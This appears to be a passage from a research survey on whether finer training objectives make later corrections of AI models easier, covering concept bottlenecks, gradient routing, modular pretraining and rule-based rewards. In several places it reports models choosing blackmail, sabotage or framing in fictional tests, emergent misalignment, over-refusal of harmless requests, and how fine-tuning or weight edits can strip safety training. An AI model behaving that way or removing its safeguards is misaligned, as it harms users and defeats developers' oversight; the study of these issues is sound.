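The size of the edits fits the earlier calculation, in which a small gap between boys and girls required a large weight. On Waterbirds with ResNet-18, Opus's typical change to the head was about five times as large in standard networks as in networks prepared with ERT.

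Even successful edits lowered accuracy on the full test set by 3 to 4 points, whichever training method Ropinski and Kranz used. Opus's first edit typically lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and its later edits recovered much of that loss. ERT can also change accuracy before any edits. It raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on Waterbirds but lowered it from 90% to 85% on PACS with a vision transformer.

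Most of the comparisons rest on one trained network per method and eight edits, so small differences mean little. The benefit also depends on the editor. Two weaker language models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, did not gain reliably from ERT.

### Adding fine labels to a coarse classifier

The appendix of the same study contains a more direct test of objective granularity. To choose which training methods to give the language models, Ropinski and Kranz first tried ten methods with six scripted editors. One method kept the broad output labels but added a loss for predicting the fine concept. The pictures, the network and the scripts were the same as for standard training, so this comes close to changing only the granularity of the target. These are the average net scores over five training runs:

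| Training method | Waterbirds, 20 epochs | Waterbirds, 100 epochs | CIFAR-100, 20 epochs | CIFAR-100, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Added fine concept labels | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Label smoothing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| ERT | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Fine labels helped considerably on Waterbirds but not at all on CIFAR-100. Hong and colleagues' theory may explain the difference, since it predicts that a subclass's feature gets weaker as more subclasses share a label. Waterbirds groups about 200 bird species under two labels, while each CIFAR-100 superclass has only five subclasses. The CIFAR-100 network may already have separated its subclasses well enough that fine labels added little.

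The language models' results support this explanation. On standard CIFAR-100 networks, where the scripts scored below 0.40, Astra and Opus reached 0.64 and 0.68. On standard Waterbirds networks with the same architecture, they did only slightly better than the scripts. Much of the difficulty on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from the scripts, and finer labels would not fix that.

Label smoothing adds no fine distinctions, yet it did much better than fine labels on CIFAR-100. It lowers the target for the correct label from 1 to 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 over all the labels, which discourages extreme scores. This can help a scripted edit without improving the features. Suppose that on pictures of girls, the score for "people" exceeds the score for the new label by an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 3. An edit that shifts every gap by 11 puts the new label ahead by 1 on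 average and changes the answer for 63% of the pictures. If smoothing makes all the scores four times smaller, the average gap is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.75. An edit that again puts the new label ahead by 1 on average now changes the answer for 91%. Two of the six scripts use a fixed target lead like this. When the edits were made by language models, which can adjust the size of an edit, the gain from label smoothing on this task was smaller (0.04 for Astra and 0.13 for Opus).

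Longer training made standard coarse classifiers only slightly harder to correct here. Their scores fell by 0.02 to 0.03 between 20 and 100 epochs.

All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 labels include many kinds of birds and other animals. The standard networks had therefore learned from fine labels, and a network trained only on broad ones might have gained more from the added loss. ERT also had an advantage in this test, because two of the six scripts make exactly the edits it rehearses. On Waterbirds, both ERT and Editable Neural Networks had rehearsed moving the species that the scripts later moved. The fairest comparison, between fine labels and standard training, provides the most direct support in this study for the claim that a finer target makes correction easier, but on only one of the two image datasets.

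### Making the answer depend on named concepts

A loss for fine labels encourages the features to separate concepts, but the broad answer can still depend on other features. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, computes the answer only from scores for named concepts. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's two parts. A concept predictor g turns a picture into the scores, and a label predictor f, usually linear, computes the final answer from them.

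Suppose a model's score for "waterbird" is 2 × (webbed feet) + 1 × (hooked beak) − 1.5, and a positive score means waterbird. If the model gives a picture 0.2 for webbed feet and 0.9 for a hooked beak, the total is −0.2 and the answer is landbird. If a person who can see the webbed feet changes that score to 1, the total becomes 1.4 and the answer becomes waterbird. The person doesn't have to search for the direction that represents webbed feet, because the model was trained to give each concept its own score.

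The correction fixes only one answer. As Lin and colleagues point out, the concept predictor keeps its flaw and may make the same mistake on the next picture. They therefore edit the model itself, by estimating how its weights would have turned out if the training data had been different. For a wrong concept label in the training data, the estimate is

g_new = g − H⁻¹ · (gradient with the corrected label − gradient with the wrong label),

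where H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. As a simple example, suppose g is a single number fitted to the average of 100 labels by minimizing half the squared error. Correcting one label from 1 to 0 raises the gradient by 1, and H is 100, so g falls by 0.01. This is exactly the change in the average. For a deep network the formula is only an approximation.

After correcting g, they adjust f because the scores it receives have changed. The same approach can remove a training picture or a whole concept. To remove "hooked beak", they set its score to zero, so that it adds nothing to a linear label predictor's output, and then adjust the remaining weights. They report that these edits keep most of the model's usefulness and take much less computation than retraining.

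The edits are meant to give the same result as retraining the model, so they suit deletion requests better than requests for an answer that retraining would not produce. Concept bottleneck models also need concept labels for their training pictures, and they are often less accurate than ordinary classifiers.

### When concept scores contain extra information

A named score can contain more than its name suggests. Suppose ducks and gulls both have webbed feet, and this is the model's only concept. The true concept can't separate the two birds, but the model could learn to give ducks a score of 0.9 and gulls 0.8, and the label predictor could use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model gains beyond the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

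Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy with true concepts, 0).

If ducks and gulls are equally common and the model always tells them apart, Λ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose the model gives a gull a score of 0.3 for webbed feet and a person corrects it to 1. The concept is now right, but the label predictor receives a score closer to that of a duck, so the correction can make the final answer worse.

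One remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor uses it, but the model in the example could then no longer tell ducks from gulls. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states that leakage makes concept bottleneck models harder to interpret and correct.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage doesn't have to prevent corrections. Several models designed to allow leakage responded to corrections at least as well as models with very little of it. Some of them represent each concept with a list of numbers, and a correction replaces that list with another that is also computed from the picture, which can preserve the extra information. For this to work, the information about each concept must still be in a clearly defined place. This requirement seems more realistic than requiring concepts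 to contain no other information, because a list of concepts that people write in advance will usually be incomplete.

### Units that respond to one thing at a time

Training can also encourage separate features without naming any concepts. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) did this in a language model with 125 million weights. Many of the model's internal units combine two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes A × B, which is high when both detectors respond, and another computes A × (1 − B), which is high when A responds and B doesn't. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the products are 0.72 and 0.18.

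To make the detectors decisive, Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v) on each detector's value v, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Averaged over many inputs, the penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the detector's average value. It is zero for a useful detector that is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, but also for one that is always 0. Training mostly produced the useless kind, and only 2% of the detectors in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stayed both decisive and responsive to the input. Oskin fixed this by also penalizing detectors whose values varied too little. Together with a setting that each unit learns for how far it behaves like an ordinary one, this raised the share to 78%, and the model predicted text about as well as a conventional one.

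Oskin then edited single units to make chosen words more likely, and compared the results with equally effective edits to the conventional model. At places in the text where the edited unit was inactive, edits to the new units changed predictions less, by a factor of only 1.4 in the first three layers, 184 in layers seven to nine, and 52 in the last three. Averaged over all places, the two kinds of edit changed predictions by similar amounts, with divergences of 0.019 and 0.026. Measuring side effects only where the unit is inactive would also miss damage to a sibling that activates the same unit. If a unit responds to both horses and donkeys, an edit meant for horses could change predictions about donkeys without that counting as a side effect.

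A further penalty on correlations between detectors addresses part of this problem. Without it, a single concept typically involved 562 units active together. With the strongest penalty, a concept had its own unit, and edits had about a hundredth as much effect elsewhere. The model's performance on ordinary text did not get worse. Oskin warns that shared features may help a model combine familiar concepts in new ways, an ability these tests did not measure. Each result comes from a single training run of a small model.

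The penalties required no concept labels, and the model was still trained to predict the next token. This supports the idea that developers can make a model easier to edit by rewarding it for keeping features separate, without making its prediction target finer.

### Choosing in advance where a capability is stored

Developers can sometimes find where a capability is located in an ordinary model after training. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) traces capabilities to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, and removes those capabilities by switching the heads off. But it cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that editing the weights where information seems to be stored is not always the most effective way to change a model's behavior.

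In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose before training where in the model a capability should be learned. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by masks that depend on the example, so that examples with a given label, such as virology, mainly change one chosen region. The loss function stays the same. After training, the developer deletes that region.

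They tested this in a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 words related to virology. Deleting the region initially raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on text about biological hazards. They then briefly trained the model on general text to repair it, and on two hazardous examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the hazardous text, but only 0.03 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the region had also learned related knowledge.

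Once a region of the model has features for the marked examples, the model also uses them for similar unmarked ones, and is under less pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It helps when labels are incomplete, but removing one concept could then damage related ones. When the researchers routed the word "California" to a single internal number, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", so a developer who tried to remove only California might also remove Oregon.

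Routing can also separate behaviors learned from rewards. Cloud and colleagues trained a policy to move around a grid with two kinds of goal, one wanted and one unwanted. They routed what it learned from each kind of goal to a different module, then used only the module for the wanted kind. When the type of goal was visible 5% of the time, this worked about as well as other methods that had six times as much information. The method works only if the remaining module produces sensible behavior by itself, which it may not do in more complicated policies.

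Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, give some evidence about how removing knowledge of one field affects neighboring fields. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to a small set of weights, which they then deleted. They also trained one model without the biology articles and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. On the three neighboring fields, the routed model did worse than the model trained without biology alone but better than the one trained without all four fields. It knew less biology than either, and needed about 5% more computing to reach the same performance on general topics.

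The removal was also hard to reverse. Further training on a mixture that included biology took 350 steps to restore the lost performance, the same as for the model trained without articles from any of the four fields. It took 50 steps after a conventional unlearning method. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unmarked. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it.

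In 2026, a larger version gave each sensitive field its own removable module. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer of a language model. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where Eᵢ is a module and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core module is always on. Text about virology always updates the virology module and updates the core only part of the time, so a higher share makes the model better at virology but harder to separate from it.

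A test of the method used children's stories with four removable topics. It measured performance as the amount of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss, as a percentage of the full amount. Performance on topics left switched on was 95%, compared with 96% for separate models trained on filtered data. On one topic that was switched off, it was 61%, compared with 65% with filtering. A model that has never seen a topic can still write about it using what it learned from other stories, so a score of 61% does not necessarily mean that removal was weak.

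Roland and colleagues found that the modules also closely matched filtering for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, and in models with up to 5 billion weights. The modules required one training run instead of five. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the results preliminary and says it has not used the method in any of its production models.

Like category tokens for refusals, these modules give a developer separate controls only for categories chosen before training. ERT improved edits to species that were not rehearsed in training, but none of the routing experiments tested a division finer than the planned categories. If a developer later had to remove one family of viruses but keep the rest of virology, both would be in the same module, and the developer might face the same problem as with a single label for boys and girls.

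## Should developers choose objectives partly to keep corrections possible?

Developers pay for a finer objective during training, but they benefit only if a later correction needs the distinctions it makes. A simple test is to pay for the finer objective when

extra cost < (probability of needing a correction) × (saving on that correction).

The extra cost includes labels, computing and any loss of accuracy. The saving includes the harm that a faster correction would prevent.

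In an example with invented numbers, finer labels cost $200,000 and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance of needing a correction. The correction would cost $300,000 with the labels, but $2 million without them because the developer would have to retrain the model. The expected saving is 0.3 × $1.7 million = $510,000, so the labels are worth buying. They would break even if the chance of needing a correction were about 12%.

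Either of two changes to the example would reverse the answer. If the labels make the right distinction for only one in four likely corrections, the expected saving falls to $127,500. If a separate filter could fix the problem for $500,000, the labels would save only $200,000 on the correction, an expected saving of $60,000, even if they always made the right distinction. The developer should therefore compare finer labels with the cheapest correction that would work, which may not be retraining.

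The saving is the hardest number to estimate. Adding fine labels made scripted edits more successful for bird species but not for CIFAR-100 subclasses, so the saving could be zero even when the labels fit the correction. The extra computation for Edit-Ready Training is easier to predict. According to Ropinski and Kranz, each training step must also process the rehearsal pictures and compute one edit by formula for each rehearsed request.

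### Keeping preferences out of training

No published work seems to address directly whether developers should choose finer targets to make later corrections easier. The closest is *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), in which the economist Gans asks whether developers should build a user's preferences into the training loss or apply them to the model's predictions afterward.

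Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a post is harmful, and missing a harmful post is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The best rule is to block a post when the probability exceeds

(cost of wrongly blocking) / (cost of wrongly blocking + cost of missing) = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

A developer can train the filter to estimate probabilities accurately and then set the threshold at 0.2, or give harmful posts four times the weight in the loss and keep the threshold at 0.5. Both methods block the same posts if the filter has learned the same things either way.

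But the loss also affects what the filter learns. Training a filter only to decide whether posts are above or below 0.2 does little to make it distinguish a post at 0.3 from one at 0.7. Suppose it gives both a score of 0.5, and the two kinds of post are equally common. If the developer later decides that both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5, and a filter that distinguished the two kinds would be wrong about these posts 30% of the time. The filter that scores them the same would be wrong 50% of the time at any threshold.

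Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training without preferences is at least as good as training with them for every later decision. The main condition is that adding preferences reduces the model's gain from learning more. In the example, this holds for weights of 1 and 0.25 but not for weights of 4 and 1, which have the same ratio, because larger weights also increase the gain from learning.

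Gans applies similar reasoning to language models. Training on human feedback favors one fixed weighting of criteria. This helps if the objective is stable and the reward is accurate, but it reduces flexibility if developers later want a different weighting.

The opposite choice can be better when people find detailed predictions hard to use. Gans cites a study in which radiologists overrode confident and well-calibrated AI predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. In his model, building in the preferences is better when

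cost of attention per unit of information > (value lost) / (information people no longer have to process).

However, as Gans points out, a developer can often train the model on detailed predictions and show users a simple recommendation. A classifier can likewise train on "boy" and "girl" and display "people" for both.

Gans studies preferences in the loss, not the granularity of labels, so his theorems don't settle the question for a "people" classifier. But merging the labels for boys and girls is similar to putting preferences in the loss, because in both cases the developer assumes that later needs will not change.

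### Why models need corrections after release

Policies change faster than developers can collect training data. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat (*AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*) that OpenAI spent so long discussing the details of a policy that "by the end, the policy may have already evolved." *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose rapid spread led governments to issue urgent safety policies. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that it is impractical to rerun the whole alignment process whenever regulations or cultural norms change or new failures are discovered.

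Keeping an old objective could also affect the people who use a model. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate personal assistants that learn their users' values and pull the users toward those learned values. An assistant with a learning rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap to the user's current values at each step. When social conditions change, a strong pull toward the older values slows the user's adjustment, an effect they call value lock-in. The formulas assume this pull, so the simulation shows its consequences but not its size in practice.

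A quick patch may also leave the unwanted ability in place. One argument is that fine-tuning rewards or penalizes outputs, not inner knowledge, so a model can learn not to show an ability without losing it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo the safety training of a leading language model.

For dangerous knowledge, later work largely supports this argument. *DETER* (2026) describes unlearning after training as often brittle, because relatively little further training on the subject restores the model's performance. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), when removal for safety fails, the skill is typically suppressed but recoverable, and when an attempt to remove a bias fails, harm typically shifts to other groups.

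There is also some evidence from inside models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on correct health information. Its answers improved, but the activity of a feature they call the "toxic persona" fell only part of the way back to its original level. The remaining activity doesn't prove that the model would misbehave again.

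A correction can also go wrong when the examples are good but their context is unclear. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned from accurate accounts of animals jumping off high cliffs and then applied that behavior to questions about human safety. A training target that separated descriptions of animals from advice to people might prevent this.

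However, some later corrections work well. *Thomson* (2026) reports on retraining two language models to change their political lean on contested geopolitical topics. Both gained about 75 points on a 100-point scale, while general ability stayed within a point of where it started and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. The comparison methods changed the political lean less and reduced refusals more. Better correction methods therefore leave developers with less to gain from a finer original objective.

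### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI cites ease of later correction as a reason for its choice of objective. Its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the method as "easy to update if the desired model behavior changes" and states that the company has used such rewards since launching GPT-4.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how some annotators, when ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, preferred answers with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. Fixing a mistake like this in ordinary human feedback often means relabeling old data or collecting more.

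Their alternative asks a language model to check simple statements about each response, such as whether it contains an apology or judges the user. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model and φᵢ is usually the probability that statement i is true. The researchers write rules about which combinations are best. They then choose the weights wᵢ so that, for each pair of responses a and b in which the rules prefer a, a's total exceeds b's by at least 1. The loss for a pair is

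max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

If a scores 3.0 and b scores 2.4, the loss is 0.4. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to tune the checks.

In human evaluations, the model trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety rankings avoided all unsafe content but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The two methods also used different data and different judges, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity.

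In another experiment, which more closely resembles a later correction, Mu and colleagues added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. Policies trained with the combined reward were safer and refused harmless requests 10% less often than those trained with the old reward model alone. Adding rules can therefore repair an outdated reward model without replacing it. But the developer still has to train the policy again, and the experiment doesn't show whether the policy changed only in the intended ways.

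Applying the rules also requires a capable model. The largest model checked the statements with 94% accuracy, and the smallest with 44%. OpenAI acknowledges that rules suit some tasks better than others, and that it is harder to write rules for what makes a good essay, for example.

### Anthropic's choice of explanations over rules

Anthropic moved in the other direction when it replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a document that gives reasons. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company argues that a model that understands the reasons can apply broad principles in new situations, while specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, such as helping with a bioweapons attack, because rules are more predictable and easier to test.

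In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give two main reasons for preferring judgment to rules. They think Claude is capable enough to use judgment, and they expect a few well-understood rules combined with judgment to generalize better than many unexplained rules. They suggest, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

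Neither reason is about making later corrections easier. Askell and colleagues do treat correction as important. They want Claude not to undermine people's ability to find and fix its flaws, and they expect to revise the document. But these points concern how the model should behave when people correct it, not whether its training targets make it easy to change one behavior without changing others.

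Experiments give some support to broad principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained dialogue models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants and expressed no interest in power, but more detailed lists of principles gave better control over particular harms. Mu and colleagues object that a general instruction to choose the less harmful response leaves the judging model to decide what counts as harmful.

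In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to correct a model that sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar situations lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and led to better behavior on a broader assessment.

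These results are a good argument against training only on examples of the failure, but they don't show that coarse targets are better. A response that explains the right choice is a more detailed target than one that only makes it. A developer can also combine broad explanations with fine-grained labels, since labeling a response as medical advice doesn't require a rigid rule about medical advice.

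Training on broad principles may not work reliably either. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests an extra stage of training meant to teach general motivations before the usual alignment training. The benefits extended inconsistently to behaviors the researchers could not demonstrate directly, and small amounts of conflicting data could override the motivation. The experiments mostly used one simple setting and one run per condition. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behavior they learned first. The same narrow correction could therefore generalize differently in two models.

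### Unplanned distinctions and short-lived models

The most serious objection to finer objectives is that nobody can list all the distinctions that later corrections will need. Adding more labels makes it less likely that a needed distinction is missing, but it costs more and, as Pirovano and colleagues found, can lower accuracy on the broad task.

However, developers can predict some of the distinctions that later corrections will need. OpenAI's example policy already separated erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and gave different instructions for different requests within each area. People are likely to argue about such boundaries again, so labeling them is a better choice than dividing the data at random. Rehearsing corrections may help with distinctions that nobody predicted, since Edit-Ready Training improved edits to concepts that were not part of the rehearsal.

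A finer objective also has less time to prove worthwhile when a model is used only briefly. Mu and colleagues describe a chatbot whose developer periodically retrains it to match an updated specification. After an assessment of Claude 4 found misbehavior in fictional dilemmas, Anthropic changed the training of later models.

But rules and labels can outlast the model. If the $200,000 of labels in the earlier example serve four successive models, they cost $50,000 per model, and their break-even probability falls from about 12% to 3%. Models with public weights can also stay in use long after their developers have moved on to newer ones.

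How hard developers train toward an objective also matters. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) reports that post-training both creates default recommendations and makes them hard to reverse by instruction. Dierking and colleagues find that one-sided training can make models less steerable, and they recommend weighing this loss against the benefits of stronger optimization. Weaker optimization needs no finer labels, so it may be the cheaper way to keep some corrections possible.

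### Making a model easier to edit also makes it easier to misuse

Anyone who has a model's weights can use the same controls as its developer. If a developer adds a separate refusal token to make refusals adjustable, someone else can use it to turn many of them off. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which presents a method for editing individual parts of a model, warns that such edits can also remove safeguards or amplify biases. It recommends testing edited models broadly, documenting their intended use and considering limits on access to edits that affect safety.

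This objection is weaker when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders can't edit them directly. Some risk remains, though, because some services let customers train models further. A developer who publishes the weights could keep the editable version and release a copy with the sensitive parts deleted, since Shilov and colleagues found such deletion hard to reverse.

Deleting knowledge from a model gives up some flexibility, because if attackers can't easily restore it, neither can the developer. The developer therefore has to decide which changes should stay easy. Keeping the tone of refusals easy to adjust is probably safe, but keeping knowledge of dangerous viruses easy to restore is not. The expected harm from misuse is one of the disadvantages to weigh when comparing a model that is easy to edit with one that isn't.

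### Filtering, policy text, classifiers and retraining

Developers who don't want to change the objective have several other ways to control a model's behavior:

| Approach | What the developer must know before training | What a later change requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer objective | Which distinctions will matter | New weights, thresholds or edits | Labels may miss the distinction |
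| Filtered training data | Which subjects to exclude | Retraining | Hard to reverse |
| Policy text at run time | That the model must be able to follow policies | Rewriting the text | More computing; imperfect obedience |
| Separate classifier | Nothing about the later policy | New examples and a retrained classifier | The main model stays the same |
| Full retraining | Nothing about the later policy | A new training run | Cost and delay |

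Filtering training data is the strongest choice for knowledge that a public model should never have. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. *DETER* combines filtering with suppressing the subject during training, which more than doubled the resistance from filtering alone. Both methods need a known subject to target, so neither is an obvious remedy for a behavior such as flattery, which can appear in conversations about anything.

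Policy text is the easiest to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that take a developer's policy as input along with the content to classify. The developer can revise the policy without retraining the model, which OpenAI gives as a reason for the design. OpenAI also uses a similar tool internally, which lets it update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing. To reduce this computing, small classifiers first pick out the content that needs a closer look.

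An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from thousands of labeled examples, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Retraining a classifier is usually far cheaper than retraining the main model. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its models that take the policy as input, which makes such classifiers a better choice for a complex policy that rarely changes.

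It is less clear how reliably general-purpose models follow policy text. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two models with 7 to 8 billion weights to decide whether to remove or allow posts, first without a policy and then with a more permissive or stricter one. They report that the models kept their original decision in 20% to 90% of the cases where it conflicted with the policy. After fine-tuning on examples of the new policy, the models changed their decisions more often in two of eight tests and less often in six.

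These figures probably overstate the problem. Barreto and colleagues counted a conflict with the stricter policy whenever a model had originally allowed a post, even if the stricter policy also allows it. In one hate-speech test, 99 of the 127 posts counted this way were neither hateful nor offensive. After fine-tuning, the model changed its decision on only 5% of those 99 posts, but on at least 75% of the hateful or offensive ones, roughly as the policy required.

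Policy text and classifiers can handle distinctions that nobody planned for, so they will often be the easiest correction that works. A finer objective is most likely to be worth the extra effort when developers expect a particular boundary to move and the change has to be in the model itself, for example because users will run the model without a filter. For other distinctions, developers can save the fine labels and separate scores they already have, even if they train on broader ones. Saving them takes little effort, and developers can later use them to find the right examples, measure damage to siblings or train the next model on a finer target.
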